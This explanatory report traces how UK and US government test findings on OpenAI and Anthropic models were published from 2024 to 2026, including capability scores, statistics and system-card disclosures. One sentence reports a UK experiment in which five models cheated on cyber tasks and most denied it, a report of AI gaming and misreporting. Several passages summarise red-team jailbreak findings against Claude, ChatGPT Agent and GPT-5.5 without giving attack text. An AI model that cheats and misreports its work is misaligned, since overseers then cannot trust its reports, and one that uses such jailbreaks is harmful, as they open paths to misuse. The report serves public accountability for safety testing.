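# How UK and US government test findings on OpenAI and Anthropic models reached the public, 2024 to 2026

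## The two institutes and the ways their findings become public

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a small government institute that tests advanced AI models. Staff at both look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the companies' protections against misuse. They have tested models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

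The testing is voluntary, so either institute needs the developer's consent to access an unreleased model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the UK institute would not get to test new models from either company.

Both institutes have changed their names, the US one twice, so the labels "UK institute" and "US institute" are easier to follow.

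### The UK institute

Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, recalled in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher in June 2023. Over the next few months the government built a team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October 2023 the Prime Minister announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would follow, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then science secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on 2 November, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as the first of its kind in the world. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers.

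The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), explains that ministers wanted the institute because most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could check the results. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast advances in AI. Under the limits ministers set, it is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions.

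The founding paper is vague about publication. It promises "publicly accountable evaluations" and says the institute will "appropriately share its findings", which leaves it a lot of discretion. The paper lists policymakers and regulators as the first recipients, followed by companies and foreign partners, and then the public.

The first name change came on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks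 to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described as a partnership with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

The UK institute dropped some of its work at the same time. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, quoted the government's assurance that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Hogarth's insistence that its focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth was only partly right, because the institute's founding priorities included weapons, cybercrime and broken safeguards, but also "societal impacts", which covered bias, manipulation and harm to democracy.

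Reports from 2026 contradict Meyer's further view that the institute no longer seemed interested in AI systems that escape human control. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) described an experiment in which institute staff gave five leading models cyber tasks and watched for cheating. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Four months later, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

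The government's February 2025 announcement relaunching its testing institute also included a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. The partnership concerned the use of Anthropic's Claude in public services and research, and Meyer mentions no connection with testing.

On 22 July 2026 the government announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that it was dividing up the science department's work and moving the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. On its official government page, the institute now gives its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". At the end of November, the footer of the institute's own website still placed it in the science department.

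### The US institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute after the president's October 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST's August 2024 announcement of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the institute's task as developing tests and guidelines to "help accelerate safe AI innovation".

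Donald Trump rescinded the executive order soon after he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

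Under that statement, the center is to be industry's main point of contact in the government and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It is to run unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign rivals' models for hidden backdoors. It is also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. This last duty is in tension with the testing, because the same small office looks for faults in American companies' models and defends those companies' interests abroad.

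By October 2026 the center had a third name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used it on 12 October, and the full name is the title of NIST's page for the agency, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's use of "AI" during a nationwide grounding of flights. The mission hardly changed this time, since the duties on the NIST page match the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

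The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but its chain of command has become less clear. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two former officials as saying that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, and said it had no permanent leader.

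### What the institutes test for

*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model before the public can use it. If testers find that a model gives good advice on culturing a dangerous virus, the company can still retrain it, add protections or hold it back. If they find this after release, customers, and possibly criminals, can already use the model.

Capability tests and safeguard tests produce very different findings. A *capability test* measures what a model can do. For example, testers might set it loose on a practice computer network and record how far it gets. A *safeguard test* measures whether the protections on a model hold when someone asks for help they should not get. These protections include training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, monitoring accounts and banning users. Testers might pose as a criminal, ask for a working attack on a hospital's network, and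 see whether the model complies. Testers often prefer to run capability tests with the refusals switched off, because when a model refuses a task, they cannot tell whether it could have done it.

A high capability score may worry people, but it also makes the product look powerful. A failed safeguard test reveals a defect, and a detailed account of it could help someone repeat the attack. Companies therefore have more reason to care about how safeguard findings are worded, and preventing further attacks is a legitimate one.

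*Red-teaming* is an authorised attempt to defeat a system's safeguards so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. In AI the usual tool is a *jailbreak*, a way of wording or packaging a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. Many jailbreaks work for only one question, but a *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests. It might be a fixed passage of text that a user can paste above any forbidden question. A universal jailbreak is more serious because thousands of people can copy it once one person has found it.

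A test score means little without a comparison, so testers also run a *reference model*, an older model that has already been released, on the same exercises with the same tools. Suppose a new model solves 40 of 100 hacking exercises. If the reference model solves 38, the new release changes little, but if it solves only 5, the new release is a large improvement.

Test scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. *Pass@N* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same model can therefore look weak at Pass@1 and competent at Pass@10, so a summary that leaves out N can mislead readers.

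A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its testing and safeguards. Anthropic called its earlier ones "model cards". The card for a model with strong biology skills might describe the biology tests the company ran, the scores, and the filters it added as a result, and include a paragraph on what outside testers found.

### Six routes to the public, counting silence

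An institute's finding can appear in its own report, in the developer's system card or in a *developer post*, a blog post in which the company describes what government testers found in its product. It can also be included in pooled results from several unnamed models, reach a journalist or remain unpublished.

| Route | Who writes | Who signs | Who can answer for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's own report | Institute staff | The institute | The institute, and the minister above it |
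| Passage in a system card | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer post | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled results, models unnamed | Institute staff | The institute | The institute, though outsiders cannot check a result against a product |
| Leak or press report | A journalist | The news outlet | The outlet, which may not hold the data |
| Nothing | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

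The simplest case is an institute's own report. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, under the US center's name. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, so the center did not need the company's consent to test it, whereas it needs OpenAI's consent to test an unreleased model. Officials can also publish warnings under their own names, as the UK institute's two directors did in an open letter to the prime minister on 30 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

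Elected politicians can press for answers about what an institute does or does not publish. Kyle and Donelan both wrote to parliamentary committees about the UK institute, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the US institute had stopped releasing reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

When a finding appears in a system card or a developer post, a reader who suspects a mistake has to ask the company, which wrote the text but did not run the government's test. The institute that ran the test could correct the company in public, but it needs the company's consent for the next model. Officials may hesitate for that reason even if nobody makes a threat.

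Companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with the institutes. A government test gives a company credibility, and according to the UK institute's founding paper, only governments can test for some national security risks, because the work needs very sensitive knowledge. A developer also knows its own system best and may be the right party to explain a fix. These reasons make company-written accounts understandable but not independent, and in September 2025 such accounts were the main public record of the two institutes' work on safeguards.

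When a government institute pools its results across models, it writes the findings itself but does not name the products. In May 2024 the UK institute reported that the safeguards of the publicly available models it had tested were vulnerable to "even basic 'jailbreaks'", but its progress report named none of the models. Customers could learn from it about the industry's safeguards in general but not which product to avoid, and each company could assume that the worst results belonged to a competitor.

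Press reports fill some gaps, mostly about the institutes themselves. The Associated Press story on the White House arrangement relied on anonymous former officials, and the Reuters story on the same subject repeated a report by The Information, which cited unnamed officials. Both stories are useful, but neither includes test data, and readers who doubt them cannot question their sources.

The same UK progress report of May 2024 is an early example of an institute disclosing a test without its findings. In it, Hogarth briefly mentioned that the institute had tested a frontier model before its release, a test the chancellor had already announced in that year's budget. He did not name the model or the company or give the result, but promised to "share more in due course".

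The Associated Press pointed out that American car buyers have a more settled arrangement, in which government researchers crash the car, analyse the data and share it with the public. The buyer of an AI model may hear about test findings from the government, the manufacturer or a reporter, or may not hear about them at all. That choice often lies with people who have a stake in how the result sounds.

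## The joint reports of late 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the two institutes tested one model from each company before its release and wrote up the results themselves. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. These were the first findings the two had published from parallel tests of a model, according to a same-day summary by the regulatory news service MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December.

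The institutes, then abbreviated US AISI and UK AISI, published a short web page and a long technical report on each model. The web pages are titled *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The technical reports set out the methods and scores for Sonnet and for o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Both companies saw initial findings before they released their models, Anthropic at least four weeks before the public did and OpenAI at least 13 days before. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but leaves out the results.

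### Separate tests, published together

The two institutes ran separate tests, though they compared notes on method and interpretation. Each reported its results under its own name in the joint reports, so readers can tell which government produced each number. Both institutes tested the models' skill at cyber-attacks, biology, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

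Anthropic gave its upgrade the same name as the model it replaced, so the institutes called the two Sonnets "new" and "old". They compared the new Sonnet with the old Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early release of o1. They compared o1 with those three models and the new Sonnet.

Most of the tests ran the model as an *agent*, meaning it was connected to software that let it act. At each step, the institutes' software sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated computer and included the result in the next message. The tools included a command line, the programming language Python, a file editor and, for cyber tasks, a program for taking apart compiled code. On the US cyber challenges, an attempt counted as a failure if the model had not succeeded within 100 messages.

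The cyber challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Software can check the string without human judgment. Pass@10 is a sensible score for these exercises because a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

Before the scored runs, staff practised on a separate set of tasks, read the logs and fixed faults in their prompts and tools. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems remained after they ran all the tests, so they worked on those and ran the tests again. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version of o1 better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests. They did not estimate how much better, and any low o1 score may partly reflect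 these problems.

The Sonnet tests were probably biased in the model's favour, because the institutes had tuned their agents mainly on the two Sonnets. US AISI and UK AISI defended this as the cautious choice, because testers trying to catch a dangerous jump in ability should give the new model its best chance. But they conceded that it could create arbitrary differences between models, so a small Sonnet lead over an OpenAI model in November means little.

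Both reports call the testing window "limited" without giving its length. The institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and thought the results might understate what the models could do with more time or more attempts. The UK institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous.

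### What the models could do

| Test | New Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber, 40 public challenges (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber, "technical non-expert" level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber, "apprentice" level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US machine-learning improvement | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
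| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the o1 web page, US AISI and UK AISI concluded that o1 was largely "on par" with the reference models, except that it did somewhat better on cryptography challenges. They gave no overall verdict on Sonnet.

The US institute took its 40 cyber challenges from a public benchmark called Cybench, which records how long the first human team took to solve each one. No model in either report solved a challenge with a recorded time over 75 minutes, and the longest time was almost 25 hours. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the logs of o1's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

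The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately, which made it less likely that the answers had appeared in a model's training data. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little security knowledge, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in security. The new Sonnet solved five of the 14 apprentice-level challenges in the November report, and the old Sonnet solved four.

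UK staff also worked by hand with the new Sonnet on tasks it had failed alone, to see how much human help it needed. On one of the hardest, the model consistently found two of the target's three weaknesses but made no progress on the central one, even with hints. On an easier task, staff gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code, and it still failed to write a working attack. These few cases are more informative than the percentages because they show where the model got stuck and whether human help could have got it past that point, but the o1 report has no comparable section.

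In the machine-learning test, the US institute gave each agent a working AI program and asked it to improve the program's accuracy or speed. One task was to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting program, and 100% matched the best human result. The new Sonnet scored 57% and the old Sonnet 48%, which the institute did not find to be a statistically significant improvement. The institute's detailed table lists the old Sonnet's score as 46%, not 48%.

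The machine-learning scores in the two reports also cannot be compared directly, because the US institute changed its test rules between November and December. Among other changes, it raised the number of attempts from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100. The new Sonnet scored 57% under the old rules and 49% under the new ones. Under the new rules o1 scored 48%, about one point behind Sonnet, but comparing that score with Sonnet's published 57% gives a gap of nine points. When the institute counted only the best of each model's ten attempts, o1 came out slightly ahead of every reference model, with 81% against 78% for o1-preview.

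On the UK software tests, o1 did worse than the new Sonnet, and its trouble with tools may be part of the reason. One UK exercise deliberately gave the models tools that might be broken and asked them to notice. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 73% for o1-preview. But on questions that required web browsing and several steps of reasoning, o1 beat all the reference models at every level of difficulty. The UK institute described o1's results as fairly strong despite the known fault, but did not connect the fault with the 24%.

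#### Biology

The published biology results come from the US institute alone. It used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical laboratory skills. The questions, which PhD-level experts had also answered, covered DNA and protein sequences, the planning of cloning experiments, faults in lab protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. For the sequence and cloning questions, the institute gave the models a Python environment with biology software, because the experts had tools too.

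The new Sonnet did worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. Without the software, it fell well below the experts on sequences. o1 matched the experts on tables and appeared weaker on the other four sets. o1 also reached expert level on cloning when the US institute took the model's most common answer out of 20 tries, though that set has only 33 questions.

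When testing o1, the US institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to supply their own answers, and scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a length of 379, which suggests that the drop makes o1 look less capable than it is.

It is unclear what these scores imply about biological weapons. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the Sonnet tests covered practical research, not knowledge of weapons. In the o1 report, US AISI remained uncertain how the model's abilities would translate into real risks.

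All these scores are now far out of date. UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at troubleshooting in the lab. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported UK cyber results from spring 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks, and every leading model had fully solved the basic ones.

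### What a gap of one task, or four, can support

The US cyber challenges had 40 tasks. The new Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5%) and o1 solved 18 (45%). The best reference model in each comparison solved 14 (35%).

The 40 challenges are a sample of all the challenges the institute could have used, and another 40 would have produced somewhat different scores. The *standard error* estimates how different. When a model solves a share p of N tasks, the method in the o1 report works out as:

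√(p(1 − p) / (N − 1))

For o1 this is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) = 0.080, or 8.0 percentage points. The same formula gives 7.6 points for a score of 35% and 7.5 points for 32.5%.

Suppose first that each model had faced its own random set of tasks. The standard error of the gap between two models would then be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For o1 and its best rival, the gap is 10 points and its standard error is √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11. For the new Sonnet and its best rival, the gap is 2.5 points and its standard error is √(7.5² + 7.6²), or about 10.7. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real, and both of these gaps are smaller than one.

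But this calculation is too pessimistic, because all the models faced the same tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's score and affects the gap between them much less. The useful evidence for comparing two models is the tasks that only one of them solved.

US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three that none of them did. The new Sonnet and o1-preview were the best reference models, with 14 solved each. Compared with either one, o1 solved four additional challenges and missed none that the other model solved. When the results are paired by challenge across all 40, the gap is still 10 percentage points, but its standard error shrinks to √(0.10 × 0.90 / 39), or 4.8 points, so the gap is just over two standard errors.

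Four tasks are too few to trust that formula, so a coin-toss check is safer. If o1 and its rival were equally good, each task that separated them would be equally likely to favour either model. The chance that all four would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. So o1 was probably a little better at these challenges, but a firm conclusion would require more of them.

The three challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. If its true success rate on the last is one in ten, it would fail all ten attempts in about 35% of repeat tests. The institutes' exception for cryptography is fair, but it is based on very little evidence.

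Compared challenge by challenge, the new Sonnet almost matched the old Sonnet and o1-preview, which tied for best. Those two solved the same 13 challenges as the new Sonnet plus one more each, and each solved its extra challenge in only one of ten attempts. On Pass@1, the new Sonnet led o1-preview by 26.5% to 25.8%. When the US institute ran the models again for the December report, the new Sonnet scored 35% on Pass@10 and the old one 32.5%, reversing their earlier order.

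US AISI wrote in the technical report that the difference between 32.5% and 35% was "smaller than measurement error". On the web page, US AISI and UK AISI printed the two scores side by side with only a general warning that smaller differences might fall within the margins of error. They did not say which differences were small, and they gave no standard errors. The page also lists apprentice-level scores of 36% and 29%, a difference of one task out of 14. A reader who saw only the web page would reasonably conclude that the new Sonnet was slightly behind on one cyber test and clearly ahead on the other, but the data support neither conclusion.

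The evidence for a machine-learning gap is only slightly stronger. In the detailed table, the new Sonnet scores 11 points higher than the old one, and a paired calculation over the nine tasks gives a standard error of about 8 points. The new Sonnet did better on six of the nine tasks and much worse on one, which involved making a language model run faster.

### Two figures for o1's apprentice-level score

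The o1 documents give different figures for the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks o1 solved. The technical report's summary of cyber findings gives 46% for o1, the same as for the new Sonnet. The UK institute's detailed results, a few pages later, give 36% for o1 and 46% for the new Sonnet, as does the web page.

The 36% figure is better supported. It appears where the UK institute sets out its own results, and it fits the scores by type of task, which were 36% for finding weaknesses at this level and 38% for exploiting them. It is also on the web page, which the institutes last updated on 4 February 2025. The 46% could easily be a copying error that put the new Sonnet's score in o1's place.

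However, a score of 36% is impossible with the 13 apprentice-level tasks that the UK institute says there were. Four out of 13 is 31% and five is 38%. The new Sonnet's 46% does fit, as six out of 13. The November report had 14 tasks at this level, and five out of 14 is 36%, but no whole number out of 14 gives 46%. A single set would need at least 28 tasks to produce both percentages, and the UK institute's whole collection had only 47, most of them easier.

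The stated count of 13 may be wrong, since the reports contain similar errors. In the same chapter, the UK institute gives o1 a Pass@10 score of 60% on a group of three tasks, which is impossible. The US institute describes nine machine-learning tasks in the o1 report but lists scores for eight. The Sonnet report gives 22 October as the model's release date on one page and 10 October on the next.

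So the institutes kept the 36% figure, which is probably the better one, but the published documents do not establish which is correct. The web page gives the date of its update but not what changed. The difference is scientifically trivial, because a score on 13 tasks has a standard error of about 14 points. It matters more to readers of the headline figures, because it determines whether they see o1 as level with its rival or ten points behind.

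### Safeguards, and what the institutes left out

The safeguard results on Sonnet were the most uncomfortable for Anthropic. The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks and found that they got past the model's built-in safeguards "in most cases". The UK institute used public and private jailbreaks and found that people could "routinely" get past the safeguards. On the web page, the institutes added that both results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and that companies have protections against misuse beyond those built into the model. They did not mention any changes Anthropic had made in response.

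The UK institute was blunter in the technical report. It judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests, and that some of the attacks were basic and already known. It published success rates for several attacks but identified some only by labels such as "Known Attack #1". This is a useful precedent because it shows that a government can publish a measured failure in a named product without telling readers how to repeat it.

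The UK institute wrote one of its sets of harmful requests in consultation with the Home Office. An AI grader marked the answers. For each combination of model, question set and attack, staff checked at least 80 answers the grader had marked as compliant, and agreed with it more than 90% of the time. In the question-and-answer tests, the grader recorded whether the model went along with the request, not whether its answer was correct. Those results therefore show that the refusals failed, but not that a criminal would have received useful help.

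The o1 report has no safeguard section, and the institutes did not explain why. The version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. This may be the reason, since a safeguard test might have revealed little about the finished product. The two reports therefore gave the public a government finding that Anthropic's safeguards were weak but no finding about OpenAI's, and a reader could easily take that absence as a good sign for o1.

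Both reports omit the UK institute's biology findings. In each, the institute wrote that it was not publishing them "at this time", again without giving a reason. Both web pages still included a similar statement after updates in February and March 2025. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a detailed account of what a model knows about dangerous pathogens could help the wrong people. But the institute could have stated in a sentence whether the models came near expert level, as the US institute did for its own tests.

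### The disclaimer and an outside reading

Both technical reports open with a disclaimer from US AISI and UK AISI that the results "should not be interpreted as an indication of whether" any tested system is "safe or appropriate for release". The tests covered a narrow set of abilities at one point in time, and judging risk would require much more, such as evidence of how people misuse the models. The disclaimer fits the limits that ministers had set on the UK institute.

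The same disclaimer contains an odder statement, that the comparisons between models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". Nearly every headline number on the two web pages is a comparison between models. The institutes meant that nobody should choose a product on this basis, with good technical reason, because the agents suited some models better than others. But most people would read the web pages, which leave out most of these caveats, including the sentence about safety and release.

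The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took the Sonnet results as a serious warning. It argued that the model could match or beat human experts at some work with DNA and protein sequences, that its safeguards failed against public jailbreaks, and that together these were "a terrible combination". It wrote that in any other industry, a key product that failed key safety tests would face a recall.

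The group read the safeguard finding correctly and gave it due prominence. It also noted an important caveat, unfavorable to the company, that testers with little time will miss jailbreaks the public later finds. And it asked what should happen when a model does badly, an obvious question that the institutes had avoided.

The group's case on biology is much weaker. It mentioned the one question set on which the new Sonnet beat the experts and left out the three on which it did clearly worse. It treated skill with sequences as evidence about engineering harmful pathogens, although the US institute had not tested knowledge of weapons. It also left out the disclaimer, which bears directly on the comparison with a recall, because a car that fails a crash test has failed to meet a standard and the institutes had set none for Sonnet. At minimum, the group wanted Congress to authorise the US institute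 formally so that the testing could continue, which was a more modest demand than a recall.

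## Government testing in the developers' system cards

Both joint reports came out after the models they covered had been released. On launch day, the developer's system card was the only public source for the two governments' findings, and in 2024 the system cards contained almost nothing about them.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, has one sentence about the institutes, printed twice. Anthropic wrote that they had jointly tested the model before deployment as part of its "continued effort to partner with external experts". Anthropic did not say what they had tested or found, although it had already seen initial findings.

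The sentence appears a second time just before Anthropic's own results on catastrophic risks, where the company concluded that Sonnet did not need ASL-3, its stricter tier of protections. The two governments took no position on that conclusion, but a reader could easily assume from the placement that they agreed. Their disclaimer about safety and release did not appear until November.

The addendum also includes a refusal test, in which the new Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, down from 96.4% for the old one, though it also refused fewer harmless prompts by mistake. Anthropic did not present this as a test of resistance to jailbreaks, so the figure does not contradict the institutes' later finding that people could routinely get past the safeguards. But for four weeks the public had this refusal rate and no government finding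 on attempts to get past the safeguards.

OpenAI (2024) acknowledged the gap in the o1 system card, writing that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report". The card also describes the o1 family as OpenAI's most robust models to date against jailbreaks. The institutes' report on o1 has no safeguard section, so no government result supported or contradicted that description.

In 2024 the companies had a reasonable excuse for not printing the institutes' unfinished results, because doing so would have pre-empted the institutes, which were about to publish. The excuse is weaker for the next Claude model that the institutes tested jointly, because they do not seem to have published a report on it.

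### Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reused its 2024 sentence almost word for word, with the new model's name. It added that the institutes had made independent assessments covering cybersecurity, the model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also promised the institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of its own capabilities report, but the public would not learn what the institutes had found.

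The UK institute (AISI) does not seem to have published its own report on Opus 4. None appears among the posts listed on its website, which go back to February 2024. Anthropic had placed the model under ASL-3 as a precaution, so the public had more reason to want an outside assessment of it than of Sonnet.

Anthropic's own scores are a poor substitute. Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. In the US institute's earlier test, the new Sonnet solved 13 of 40. But Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, while the US institute allowed ten. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, going from ten attempts to 30 raises its chance of success from 65% to about 96%, so some of the apparent progress may come from the extra attempts.

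Anthropic did not arrange new pre-deployment tests with governments for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, because it considered the model only a small improvement. The model's scores support that judgment. For example, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges in a subset of Cybench, while Opus 4 solved 16. Anthropic told readers that the outside assessments described in the earlier card "remain relevant for understanding" the new model's risks, but the only details that card gives about them are the names of two institutes and three subject areas.

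### ChatGPT Agent and the first adverse finding

In July 2025, OpenAI published a much more informative card for ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI gave both institutes early access to prototypes so they could attack the protections against biological misuse. Those protections included the model's training to refuse and two layers of automated monitoring. The first layer picked out conversations about biology, and the second, a reasoning model, judged whether an answer was safe to show.

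The UK institute began by testing an older model, o3, with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. This was the most serious outside finding on safeguards in the card. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours on the same product and found three weaknesses, each of which let attacks past some layers of defence but not all.

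OpenAI supplied the harmful questions for the test, so the result of seven covers only the dangers the company had thought to ask about. It also gave the UK institute material that outsiders lack, including its policy text and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI rightly pointed out that this made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for a criminal, although a criminal would have no time limit.

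OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven attacks and would share the updated system with the UK institute for more testing. The public therefore had only OpenAI's statement as evidence of the final fixes, though the institute had presumably seen earlier fixes during the four rounds.

The card contains no finding from the US institute. A September 2025 post by OpenAI suggests an ordinary reason: the US team used its early access mainly to learn how the system worked and attacked it after release. In July, before that post, readers could not tell whether the institute had found nothing, had not finished, or had found something that OpenAI preferred to leave out.

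### GPT-5.5: UK numbers and US adjectives

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, has separate passages for each institute and each subject. Both institutes received one version representative of the launch model and another that refused less often.

The passages on US testing include no scores. In biology, the US institute worked with other parts of the government to test whether the model could help experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, the testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in such abilities compared with a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse. Without more detail, "broad" is hard to interpret, because a sharp increase in a single dangerous skill would be consistent with that statement.

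In cybersecurity, the US institute found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and a test of finding software flaws. The institute's experts also tested the model manually and saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model.

The UK passage on cyber skills is closer to what the institutes published in 2024. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% at Pass@5, with a margin of error of 12.9 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8 points. OpenAI did not give the number of tasks, but it can be calculated from the margins. A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors, and the formula from the o1 report reproduces both margins if there were 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. The gap is therefore four tasks, the same as between o1 and its best rivals on the US challenges, and it is no stronger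 as evidence. Readers of the o1 report could see which tasks separated the models, but the GPT-5.5 card has no task-by-task results.

Other evidence in the card favours the newer model. GPT-5.5 led at Pass@1, by 66.7% to 52.4%. It was also the first of OpenAI's models in the comparison to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that the UK institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. It succeeded in one of ten attempts; the record was three of ten. It failed a separate exercise on an industrial control system.

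The UK institute judged from the network result that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in. It noted that the exercise lacked many of the defences real networks have. Scores were still rising when the model reached the institute's limits on how much text it could process, so the results may understate the model's ability.

The Decoder reported an expert-level score of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, but the card's UK passage gives that figure for GPT-5.4. The most likely explanation is a later run or a different way of counting attempts. The difference between 71.4% and 66.7% is well within the margin of error.

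The UK finding on safeguards was worse for OpenAI. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its protections several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final protections worked.

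OpenAI deserves credit for telling customers about a serious failure and an unverified fix. But in the card's next paragraph, it weakens this disclosure by adding that the launch version had blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from a different set of outside tests. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for confirmation that OpenAI had fixed the UK institute's jailbreak.

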